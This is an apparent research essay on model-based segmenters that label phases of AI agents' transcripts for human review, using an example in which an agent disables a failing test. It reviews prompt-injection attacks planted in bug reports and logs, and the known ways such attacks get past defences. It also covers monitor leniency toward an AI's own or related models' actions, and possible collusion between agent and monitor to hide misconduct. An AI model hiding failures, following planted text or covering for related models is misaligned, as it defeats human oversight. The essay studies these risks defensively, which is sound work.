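Labels that state a segment's purpose are probably easier to sway than verdicts about vulnerabilities, because a capable reviewer can find a vulnerability in the code whatever the comments claim, but the code often doesn't show what a segment is for. This is an inference from code review, since there are no direct tests on segmenters.

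For step 7 of the date parser run, the segmenter can check the label "disable failing test" against the edit, but the edit doesn't show whether "remove outdated test" is accurate. This fits the results in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, where models detected wrong file paths much more often than wrong purposes.

The instructions also differ. A code reviewer looks for problems, so it has some reason to doubt a reassuring comment. A segmenter's job is to describe what happened, and a commit message is already a short description of that. Reusing the message as a label is usually sensible, because most commit messages are roughly accurate.

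However, a false purpose could be easier to notice in a transcript than in a code change, because a transcript contains more evidence. The segmenter can see the user's request and the test failing at step 6, just before the agent disabled it. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, adding 20 lines of surrounding code lowered the detection of false purposes for five of the six models. But surrounding code contains little evidence of why someone made a change, and a record of the preceding steps may contain much more.

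The effect on boundaries is harder to guess. A commit is a natural place to end a segment, and its message suggests that everything in it belongs together. If the agent commits the parser repair and the disabled test together with a message about the parser, the segmenter might merge steps 5–8. A boundary between the two changes is more likely if the agent commits them separately. The studies of code reviewers can't test this, because their models judge a single change and don't divide anything into segments.

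### Whether to delete comments before the model reads them

The simplest response is to delete comments from the code. Cloudflare recommends this and calls it "trivial but highly effective", but its report gives no results for code with the comments removed. Thornton tested it and advises against it because weaker models performed worse without the comments. He got the best results by having the model verify the findings of static analysis, which uses ordinary software to search code for known kinds of flaws.

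| Model | Misleading comments left in | Comments removed | Static-analysis findings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.9% | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92.0% | 91.0% | 96.6% |

The case against deleting comments is weaker than Thornton suggests. DeepSeek's 89.0% is the same rate it had on code that never had comments. It scored 4 points higher with the misleading comments, but the difference was not statistically significant, so deleting them may only have removed a chance gain. Perplexity dropped by only one point, and it was not a weak model, since it had the highest detection rate of all eight models on uncommented code. The average across the four models rose slightly, from 92.7% to 93.2%.

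The comparison isn't exact either, because the tests of the defences seem to include some of the more elaborate comments, which Thornton had tried only on an easier set of programs. His results don't show that deleting comments does much harm or good.

The 96.9% average for static analysis would probably be lower on real code, which contains flaws that static-analysis tools miss. Thornton had used such tools to confirm that every vulnerability in his benchmark was detectable, so the findings he gave the models were unusually likely to point to the right answer. Giving segmenters facts computed by a program should still help, because those facts don't depend on how the agent describes its work. In the date parser run, one such fact might be that the number of skipped tests rose from 0 to 1 at step 8.

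Another option is to keep the comments and warn the model not to trust them. Misleading comments made the five commercial models in Thornton's study lose 14 detections in total with an ordinary prompt, and 4 with a warning. In the simulated pull requests, a detailed warning reduced the flip rate from 33% to 9% for GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Llama 4's rate stayed at 88%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 16% to 25%. A developer would have to test a warning on the model that does the segmenting.

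Deleting comments has drawbacks for a segmenter that don't arise in a search for vulnerabilities. A comment is sometimes the only honest explanation of a change, such as a note that a test has been disabled because it fails. A filter that deletes comments also leaves names, commit messages and pull request descriptions in place. It would also leave the reasons for skipping tests that many testing tools let authors record in the code itself.

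Cloudflare's other suggestion, replacing variable names with neutral ones, would be riskier if a developer applied it to every name in a transcript. In the date parser run, the name of the test or its file may be the segmenter's only evidence that step 7 affects a test. Without it, the segmenter might label the segment "edit function", which would give a reviewer even less reason to open it.

Thornton also had the models review each program twice, with and without comments, and counted a vulnerability if either review found it. This raised average detection to 96.1% but required twice as many reviews. Labels are harder to combine, because there is no obvious rule for choosing between "disable failing test" and "remove outdated test". But a system could show the reviewer both labels whenever they differ, which would at least reveal that one of them depended on the agent's comment.

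## Instructions to the segmenter hidden in tool outputs

A segmenter reads text written by outsiders as well as the agent's own comments and commit messages. In steps 1–4 of the date parser run, the agent opens a bug report, and the report's full text enters the transcript as tool output. On a public project, anyone can file a bug report. If the person who filed it planted a prompt injection, the agent reads the injection during the run and the segmenter reads it afterwards.

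*AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs, assumes an attacker who can write something the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a line in a log, but can't change the user's instruction, the agent's weights or its tools. An agent is hijacked if it takes at least one action that serves the attacker. A segmenter usually has no tools, so an attacker can at most change what it reports.

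### One planted text and two models

Models differ widely in how they respond to the same injection, so a text that fails on the agent can still work on the segmenter. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in cloud logs, which record errors and other events in online services. Eight models, acting as debugging assistants, read each attack five times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5% and Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2%. If a developer runs the agent on a strong model and the segmenter on a cheaper one, the agent may ignore a text that later misleads the segmenter.

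The reverse can also happen, partly because the two models have different instructions. When Shah told the models to investigate and report without fixing anything, GPT-4o stopped running planted commands, and Llama's rate fell to 30%. A segmenter's task is similar, since it only has to describe what happened. But Shah counted only the commands the models ran and didn't count errors in their reports, so a model that ran no planted commands could still have reported the planted text as a finding.

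Recognising an injection is not always enough to resist it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected the planted text in 72% of trials, yet in 19% it ran other dangerous commands that it came up with itself. It ran none on harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence for Claude Opus 4.6 is weaker, because it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (18%) as on the attacks (16%).

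The agent can also repeat planted text in its own words. In Shah's tests, Devstral 2 justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the fix. As with the bad advice in *XYEval*, a segmenter would see only the agent's reasoning, not who supplied the idea. A defence that covers only tool outputs would miss these passages.

### Possible effects on the segments

The table shows four ways planted text could affect the date parser run, and whether a program could detect each one from the segmenter's output alone.

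| Effect | Example | Can a program detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed label | Steps 7–8 become "remove outdated test" | No |
| Suppressed boundary | Steps 5–8 become one segment | No |
| Omitted segment | The output jumps from step 6 to step 9 | Yes, the step ranges have a gap |
| Malformed or missing output | The segmenter returns no valid list | Yes |

An omitted segment is easy to detect because every step must belong to exactly one segment. An attacker who wants to hide steps 7–8 would do better to suppress the boundary before them, so that the segmenter merges them into the previous segment and leaves no gap. Nobody seems to have measured whether planted text can do this. It might work by imitating the transcript's format, so that the segmenter mistakes part of a tool output for the start or end of a step. A program that numbers the steps and passes them to the segmenter as separate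 records would make this harder.

### Measurements on log summarizers

Researchers use models to label runs that contain planted text, but they tend to give them an easier task than a segmenter's. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 classified how agents responded to an injection. It received the attacker's goal and had the planted passage marked for it, while a segmenter in ordinary use has neither kind of help.

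Models that summarise security logs are a better comparison. *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a preprint, tested GPT-4o mini on artificial log entries. Each condition had 200 entries, 120 of which recorded an attack. The researchers added planted text to one field of each malicious entry, such as the web address a visitor requested. The model read the entries one at a time. A classification counted as a failure if the model labelled a malicious entry benign. A summary counted as a failure if the model followed the planted instruction, left out the attack or concluded, contrary to the log, that the activity was harmless.

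Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's structure were much more effective. The table below shows how often they succeeded.

| Defence | False authority, classification | Imitated structure, classification | False authority, summary | Imitated structure, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
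| Fields marked as data | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Marking and a keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Marking and a fixed output format | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

The main figures are uncertain by about 7 to 9 percentage points. The researchers also tried planting text that looked encoded, and no summary failed with it. As a rough control, this suggests that GPT-4o mini rarely missed these attacks on its own and that the imitated structure caused nearly all of the 96%.

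*Poisoning the Watchtower* reports that the failed summaries rarely called an entry benign outright, although the one example it prints does. Most left out the attack, toned it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Segment labels could become vaguer in the same way, and a paired test that checks only for false statements would miss this.

*The blind sentinel*, a report self-published by Emerging Evaluations Project in June 2026, varied the amount of surrounding material. Five small open models summarised network logs in 2,250 runs, 50 per model in each of nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%), though the rates for individual conditions are more informative than this average.

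| Entries in the log collection | One planted entry | Repeated planted entries | One entry disguised as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% | 55.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 14.0% | 0% (never reached the model) |
| 100 | 0% (never reached the model) | 1.2% | 0% |

About nine in ten of the successes occurred with 10 entries. In two of the conditions, no runs succeeded because the search step that chose excerpts for the model never picked the planted entry, so these results aren't evidence that the models resisted it. Excluding the 500 runs in those two conditions, the success rate is 20.7%.

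In this experiment, an attack counted as successful if the summary passed on the attacker's contact address. Both printed examples still reported the security problem, so the results are better evidence about inserting text into a summary than about hiding an event. The report doesn't explain whether a summary that quoted the address as suspicious would count as a success. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompt included no defence.

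A segmenter has to cover every step of a transcript, so planted text always reaches it, with no search to filter it out first. Reading the transcript in short chunks may recreate the 10-entry condition, in which the planted text has few other entries to compete with. This is uncertain because the search step passed on only excerpts, so a larger collection didn't necessarily give the models more to read.

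### Running summaries

If a transcript is too long for the context window, the segmenter can read it in chunks and carry a summary forward. For chunk $C_m$, it receives the previous summary $S_{m-1}$ and returns labels $L_m$ and an updated summary $S_m$:

$$(L_m, S_m) = f(S_{m-1}, C_m)$$

Suppose the segmenter reads the date parser run in three chunks of four steps, and the bug report contains a false claim that the maintainers have decided to retire the test. If the segmenter repeats this as fact in its first summary, it will already have an explanation for the disabled test when it starts on steps 5–8. It will no longer have the bug report, so it can't check who made the claim. The summary also looks trustworthy because the segmenter wrote it.

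A corrupted summary can affect every later chunk. Take a run of ten chunks in which a false claim enters at chunk 2. If the segmenter reads each chunk separately, the claim can influence only the labels in chunk 2. With a running summary, it also reaches chunk 3. If each update then keeps the claim with probability $q$, the expected number of later chunks that receive it is

$$1+q+q^2+\cdots+q^7=\frac{1-q^8}{1-q}$$

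This comes to 5.7 of the eight later chunks if $q$ is 0.9, and 2.0 if $q$ is 0.5. Both values of $q$ are invented, and a chunk that receives the claim won't necessarily get a wrong label. A claim about the purpose of the whole task would probably survive longer than one about a single command, because every summary has to mention the task. An honest mistake by the segmenter would spread the same way.

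Saving every intermediate summary makes such errors easier to repair. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system for diagnosing failures that logs four stages, so that engineers can find the stage that went wrong and rerun the work from there. A developer could similarly rerun the segmenter from the first corrupted summary. They could also label each chunk a second time without the running summary and show a reviewer any label that changes. This would produce some false alarms, because some labels would change only because the segmenter had lost useful context.

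### Attacks on models that read developers' records

Attackers already write text aimed at models that review code. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The sample began with text meant to trigger a model's safety filter, so that the model would refuse to answer before it reported the malicious code below.

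Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malware. In the blocked cases, the model had often started to describe the malware when the filter replaced its answer with a refusal. A more capable model might not have helped, since the analysis was already going well.

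If a segmenter refused in this way, a whole chunk could go unlabelled, as it could after the format failures in Cloudflare's tests. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to other tools or a person. For a segmenter, that means showing the steps as unlabelled rather than as uneventful. Refusals could also occur without an attacker, for example when the agent's task is to analyse malware.

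Microsoft (2026) found injection attempts in public projects on GitHub. One attacker hid the injected text in a comment that a browser doesn't display but a model reading the raw page can see. A human who opened the page to check a segment label wouldn't see it. In another project, an attacker disguised instructions as a feature request. The bot that handled such requests added malicious code to a documentation file and prepared a pull request. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on a copy of a larger project.

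The GitHub bot caused harm by using its tools. The malware sample is closer to the segmenter's situation because it interferes with a model that only reports what it reads. Neither source describes planted text that changed a label in an agent's transcript.

### Marking, ranking and screening

The simplest defence is to put the transcript between markers and tell the segmenter that everything inside is material to describe. This rule is easier for a segmenter to follow than for an agent, because an agent has to act on the user's request. For the segmenter, even that request is data, and only the developer's prompt contains instructions. A program should also remove any copies of the markers from the transcript, so that planted text can't appear to end the marked section.

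In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, marking reduced the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15% for classifications, but only from 49% to 44% for summaries. Developers may also fail to apply marking everywhere. eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* describes an attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, in which an attacker's pull request led an AI agent to fetch confidential pages from another project and post them where the attacker could read them. Microsoft already marked the text that some of the agent's tools returned, but not consistently.

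Developers can also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and both take priority over tool outputs. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a training dataset for this purpose. The ranking helps only if the model can tell the sources apart. The prompt in *The blind sentinel* put the log excerpts directly between the developer's instructions, with nothing to mark the excerpts as less trustworthy.

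Marking and ranking are meant to stop a model from obeying planted text, but they don't stop it from believing a false statement. A false claim that the maintainers have retired a test, for example, contains no command, so a segmenter could follow all of its instructions and still repeat the claim in a label.

A separate tool can screen the transcript for injections before the segmenter reads it. Shah tested three of these screeners on tool results containing the 32 planted attacks. Microsoft's screener and an open-source one each detected one attack, and Google's detected none. All three detected the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log text. According to Shah, timestamps, error codes and service names make the planted text look like routine operations.

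Agent transcripts are full of this kind of text, so screening a whole transcript would probably work badly. Screening short extracts might work better, but it could produce more false alarms because many ordinary files contain instructions. Another option is to clean data according to its structure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this blocked attacks planted in computer systems' monitoring data without harming the agents' normal performance.

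When screening finds hidden instructions, the reviewer should see them. Cohen argues that text written to manipulate an analyser is itself a warning about the file. In a transcript, such text is a reason to suspect whoever wrote the file or page and to check what the agent did after reading it.

### Fixed output formats

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gives an example of a strict output format. A model assigns one of three labels to one turn of an agent's run and returns only the label and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program can reject any other output. For a segmenter, the program can also check that the step ranges cover the run without gaps or overlaps.

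A fixed list of labels also limits what an attacker can insert. It would have completely stopped the attack in *The blind sentinel*, because the model couldn't have put a contact address in a label. But an attacker can still push the model towards the wrong item on the list. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, adding a fixed format to marking raised the success rate of false authority claims against classifications from 15% to 33%. The researchers suggest that the forced choice tipped more decisions towards "benign". The format did reduce failures in summaries.

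*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a program that checked the model's responses let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That program only had to recognise information that must not get out. There is no comparable rule for checking whether a description such as "remove outdated test" is true.

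### Attackers who adapt

Defences often look much better against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who learns from failures. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who revised their text after each attempt. One defence was spotlighting, a form of data marking. Fixed attacks on agents that used it succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in an online competition found another 265 attacks that worked against it.

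*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap. Across several defences on a small Qwen model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Some defences that had done well against fixed attacks failed up to half of the time against adaptive ones.

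Newer models resist familiar attacks much better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built an attacker out of many agents that share notes and their best attempts. It still found injections that worked on models previously considered robust, and every model's resistance fell as the attacker became more capable. The researchers tested the Gemini models without the extra protections used in Google's products.

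Kurakin and colleagues had the attacker aim for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so that a model could not resist the attack just by recognising dangerous actions. This makes their experiment more relevant to segmenters than most, because a label such as "finish parser repair" isn't dangerous either, and knowledge of security gives a model little reason to reject it.

All of these attackers needed feedback. An attacker who files a bug report usually doesn't see the segmenter's labels, so keeping the labels and the prompt private should help. But an attacker who knows which commercial model does the segmenting can practise on it with their own prompt. How well such attacks would work on the real segmenter is unknown.

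A developer can also reduce the amount of outside text that the segmenter reads. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "prompt-injection surface" for the share of a judge's input that an attacker may control. If 9,000 of a transcript's 12,000 tokens are tool outputs from untrusted sources, the surface is at least 75%. One setup tested in the paper replaces each tool output with a summary written by another copy of the judge model. This shortens the outside text, but the copy still reads the original, and GPT-4o mini was easiest to mislead when summarising. Withholding all tool outputs would stop the planted text in the bug report from reaching the segmenter directly, but it would also remove the test failure at step 6.

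## When the segmenter and the agent come from the same model family

Planted text that misleads an agent may well mislead a segmenter that runs on the same model. Developers often use models from the same family for the two jobs, meaning models that come from the same developer and share training data, methods or a common ancestor. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, and a Claude model reviews the actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

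People often call the danger in this arrangement collusion, but the word covers three different problems. In the date parser run, they could look like this:

- *Shared blind spots*: the agent and the segmenter both take a skipped test for a routine matter, so neither mentions it.
- *Favouritism*: the segmenter notices the disabled test but describes it mildly, because the agent writes in a way the segmenter finds familiar.
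- *Coordination*: the segmenter works out that an accurate label would get the agent into trouble, and writes "fix parser and verify" to protect it.

Only coordination is collusion in the strict sense, because it requires one model to help the other on purpose. A reviewer can't tell which problem produced the label "fix parser and verify", but a remedy for one problem may not help with the others.

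### Shared blind spots

Suppose the agent checks its own work and misses 20% of its mistakes, and the segmenter also misses 20% of them. If the two miss mistakes independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. With $\rho = 0.5$, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. The segmenter would catch 80% of the mistakes that the agent had missed if their errors were independent, but only 40% with this correlation.

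Researchers have measured such correlations between models that judge the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six frontier models and several small open ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges to check product data for online shops. The table gives the average correlation between two judges' errors.

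| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues (frontier models) | Choose the better of two answers | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *SynthAVE* | Check a product detail against its description | 0.53 | 0.34 |

There is little evidence on different models from the same family. Kohli's panel had only two same-family pairs, and the 0.40 figure comes from three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* built its 21 judges from seven model families with three prompts each, so its same-family pairs appear to be one model answering under different prompts. These pairs are closer to a segmenter and agent that run on the same model.

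If each model misses 20% of mistakes, Kohli's correlations imply that two models from the same family would both miss 11.0% of mistakes, and two from different families 10.2%. The correlations from *SynthAVE* imply 12.5% and 9.4%. Using a segmenter from a different family than the agent would therefore probably help a little, but both models would still miss far more than the 4% of mistakes expected if their errors were independent.

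Some of the strongest correlations are between models from different families. The highest in Kohli's panel was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Accurate models also agreed on more of their errors. Developer names are an imperfect guide to which models are related, though. In one dataset, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two.

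A less capable second model makes errors that are less correlated with the first model's, but it makes more of them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open ones, but the frontier judges were right about 89% of the time and the small ones about 66%. By the formula above, two frontier judges from different developers would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a frontier judge paired with a small one on about 4.8%. The small judge's extra errors cancel most of the benefit of its independence. The small judge alone would also be wrong on about a third of items, which could mean many false alarms in a segmenter.

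Part of the measured correlation between judges' errors may come from the tasks. If the answer key is wrong, two judges that answer correctly both count as mistaken. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model, and could not rule out disagreement among the human raters as a contributing cause. Difficult items could also produce shared errors. But when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation between frontier judges barely changed on one dataset and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

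These studies compare two readers of the same short item, but an agent and a segmenter do different jobs. The segmenter may share more of the agent's mistakes than the correlations suggest, because it also reads the agent's explanation of them, or fewer, because it can see how the run turned out. Shared blind spots matter only when the agent itself failed to notice a problem. If the agent knowingly hid a failing test, what matters is whether the segmenter accepts its account.

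### When a model rates its own action

Favouritism is hard to measure because a model may prefer its own output when that output is better. Researchers can rule out a difference in quality by keeping the output fixed and changing only who appears to have produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

In the baseline condition, the model rated an action, such as a code change, that appeared in a new conversation as text from the user. In a second condition, the same action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In a third, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply. The tasks included judging whether a code change was correct, how risky it was, and how risky an action such as forwarding a confidential document would be.

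The researchers compared the ratings of code changes with test results. When GPT-5 rated its own changes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen change that passed the tests scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the change appeared as GPT-5's earlier reply, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the change in one reply. The bias raised the ratings of failing changes the most, and those are the changes for which a review would have been most useful.

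Some effects were much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change in which it had followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared to be its own action. Reversals that made a model harsher on itself were 5 to 10 times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

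Telling a model who had written the code usually changed its average ratings by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale. The bias was also much weaker, and often absent, when one model rated another's work. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished GPT-5's good and bad changes just as well when they were presented as Claude's own earlier replies. In the computer-use scenarios, ratings sometimes shifted even though the model had not produced the actions. Still, the main trigger for the bias seems to be continuing a conversation in which the model has already acted.

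A segmenter usually gets the transcript as data in a new conversation, which matches the baseline condition. The bias becomes a threat if a developer instead asks the agent to divide its own finished run into phases. This is tempting because the agent has already processed the whole run, so the request takes little extra computation. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple exchanges and did not test long runs, so the size of the effect in long runs is unknown.

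### Leniency toward related models

Other studies leave the author alone and compare how judges treat their own family's output and everyone else's. They need a different way to allow for quality. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 grade answers to 500 prompts that involved risks to children. These three models had written some of the answers, and Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 had written the rest. The researchers fitted a regression to 7,489 individual judgments:

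$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{unacceptable})=\alpha+\beta S+g_m+h_j$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the judge and the answering model belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. $g_m$ accounts for how often model $m$'s answers are unacceptable in general, and $h_j$ accounts for how strict judge $j$ is. The estimate of $\beta$ was −0.35, so being from the same family multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 0.70. For example, if judges from other families would reject 40% of a model's answers, a judge from its own family would reject about 32%.

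Each of the three families had one judge and one answering model, so "same family" here means a model grading its own answers. The regression also can't distinguish favouritism from consistency. If a model applies an unusual standard for what is acceptable, it will do so both when it writes answers and when it grades them. Similarly, if an agent treats disabling a test as acceptable, a segmenter from the same family may label it acceptable too, even if the segmenter has no preference for the agent's writing.

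The leniency in *CAREBench* is highly significant on paper, but the 7,489 judgments come from only 15 pairings of judge and answering model, and only three of these are same-family. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, shows why this matters. He reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human's description of a product, research paper or film and a description by one of the same five models. His analysis breaks each result into parts:

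$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which model $j$ chose model $i$'s text over the human's. The term $\mu$ is the average share, $a_i$ captures how much every model likes model $i$'s text, $b_j$ captures how much model $j$ likes text by models in general, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains unexplained. The bracket is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium.

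The premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so Żatuchin could not distinguish it from zero. Trials within a pairing were not independent. When he analyzed them as if they were, as the *CAREBench* regression does, the premium looked highly significant, but this exaggerated the certainty. The experiment would have detected a premium of 5 points 97% of the time, so a large one is unlikely for these models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment provides little evidence about different models from the same family, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only pair from one developer.

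The models' shared preference for model-written text was far stronger than any extra preference for their own. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If the same preference affects how models read transcripts, a segmenter from any family could find an agent's narration more convincing than a person would, so switching to a different family wouldn't help.

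*Counsel* is the most relevant of these studies to segmenters because its judges looked for errors in the individual steps of agents' runs. On customer-service tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judged runs by the smaller gpt-oss-20b and by Qwen3-235B itself. No judge flagged significantly fewer steps in runs from its own family. But this comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the runs. The judges flagged more errors by gpt-oss-20b than by Qwen3, so gpt-oss-120b could have been lenient toward gpt-oss-20b and still have flagged it more often.

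The dataset allows a fairer comparison because all the judges read the same runs and people then checked the flagged steps. The table below counts the flags where the reviewers agreed that the step contained an error.

| Judge | Confirmed errors by gpt-oss-20b | Confirmed errors by Qwen3 | Qwen3 errors per 100 gpt-oss-20b errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 195 | 119 | 61 |
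| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 130 | 115 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 | 77 | 73 |

Qwen3's number is in the middle of the last column. It should be the lowest if each judge favoured its own family, so there is no consistent sign of favouritism. But the reviewers checked only steps that a judge had flagged, so the counts leave out errors that every judge missed, which are the errors that shared blind spots would produce.

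Other work does find that judges prefer output from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found this preference in all four families it tested and related much of it to the probability the judge assigned to the text. According to Żatuchin's literature review, the judges in that study never scored their own output, and the preference was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Żatuchin also cites differences of 6.6 and 11.5 points within the GPT and Gemma families on clinical questions. Same-family preference therefore seems to exist in some settings, but its size varies too much to predict how it would affect segment labels.

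METR observed that Sol was often too charitable to the agents, which could be favouritism. Sol may instead have taken on the agents' point of view after reading millions of tokens of their reasoning, which could happen with agents from any model family. METR did not have another developer's model read the same transcripts, so there is no way to tell from its report which explanation is right.

### Coordination

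To help the agent deliberately, the segmenter would have to recognise that the transcript came from a model it had reason to help. The two models would also need a shared aim, such as keeping the reviewer from learning about the disabled test. Finally, they would need either a signal, such as an agreed phrase in a commit message, or a shared expectation about what each would do. Copies of one model might form such an expectation without communicating, because each could predict the other by considering what it would do in its place.

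Recognition may be the easiest of these, because a transcript often names the model or includes the instructions its developer gave it. Models can't reliably recognize their own writing without such clues. Żatuchin cites two studies that found no consistent ability to do so across ten models. The agent could also send a signal, since it writes much of what the segmenter reads. A shared aim is harder to establish. A segmenter that starts a new conversation has no stake in the run, so it would need some lasting goal, such as protecting related models or weakening human oversight.

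Khullar and colleagues describe earlier researchers' suggestion that a monitoring model might decline to report a harmful action when it infers that the action really came from another copy of itself and isn't part of a test. Khullar and colleagues did not test for such a plan, and they think the bias they found probably has a different cause. The models were lenient toward their own actions without being asked to be, which can look like collusion but is not evidence of intent. A developer who could rule out deliberate scheming would still have to deal with this leniency.

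The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that agents can coordinate without permission. But those agents were working at the same time and could answer one another, while a segmenter usually reads an agent's transcript later, when the two can't exchange messages. Sol also read the transcripts later, and it reported a great deal of the agents' misconduct even though it came from the same developer. That is evidence against a general habit of covering for related models, but the investigators could not check everything Sol left out, so it may still have omitted some things selectively.

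Changing one feature of a transcript at a time could help distinguish the three problems. A blind spot should persist whichever model the segmenter identifies as the author. Rewriting the narration in another style should weaken favouritism based on familiar text. Coordination should depend on whether the segmenter identifies the agent as a related model, and perhaps on whether it classifies the run as real. But a model that was deliberately helping another could behave honestly whenever it detected signs of a test, so finding no problem would be weaker evidence against coordination than against the other two.

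### Choosing the segmenter's family

Using a segmenter from another family probably makes coordination harder, because it removes the most likely basis for a shared aim. Its effect on shared blind spots is less certain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to expectation, an auditor from another family did not share fewer errors with the main judge. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

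The best combination in that study paired two sizes of Qwen, one that often withheld a verdict and one that rarely did. Its errors overlapped least with the main judge's, and using it in place of that judge raised accuracy by 10.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for the combination whose errors overlapped most. The researchers compared only six arrangements, so the result is suggestive. It supports choosing a second reader mainly by how little its errors overlap with the main judge's, and secondarily by its developer.

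Using a segmenter from a different family can also mean sending transcripts to a different company. These may contain private code, customer records or passwords, and a developer may be unwilling or legally unable to share them with a competitor. Running an open model on the developer's own computers avoids this, but that model may be worse at interpreting transcripts. In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims of progress misled Pixtral-12B far more than o4-mini, so switching from a model like o4-mini to one like Pixtral-12B for the sake of independence would probably do much more harm than good.

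A panel of families is more expensive because several models have to read every transcript. It also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

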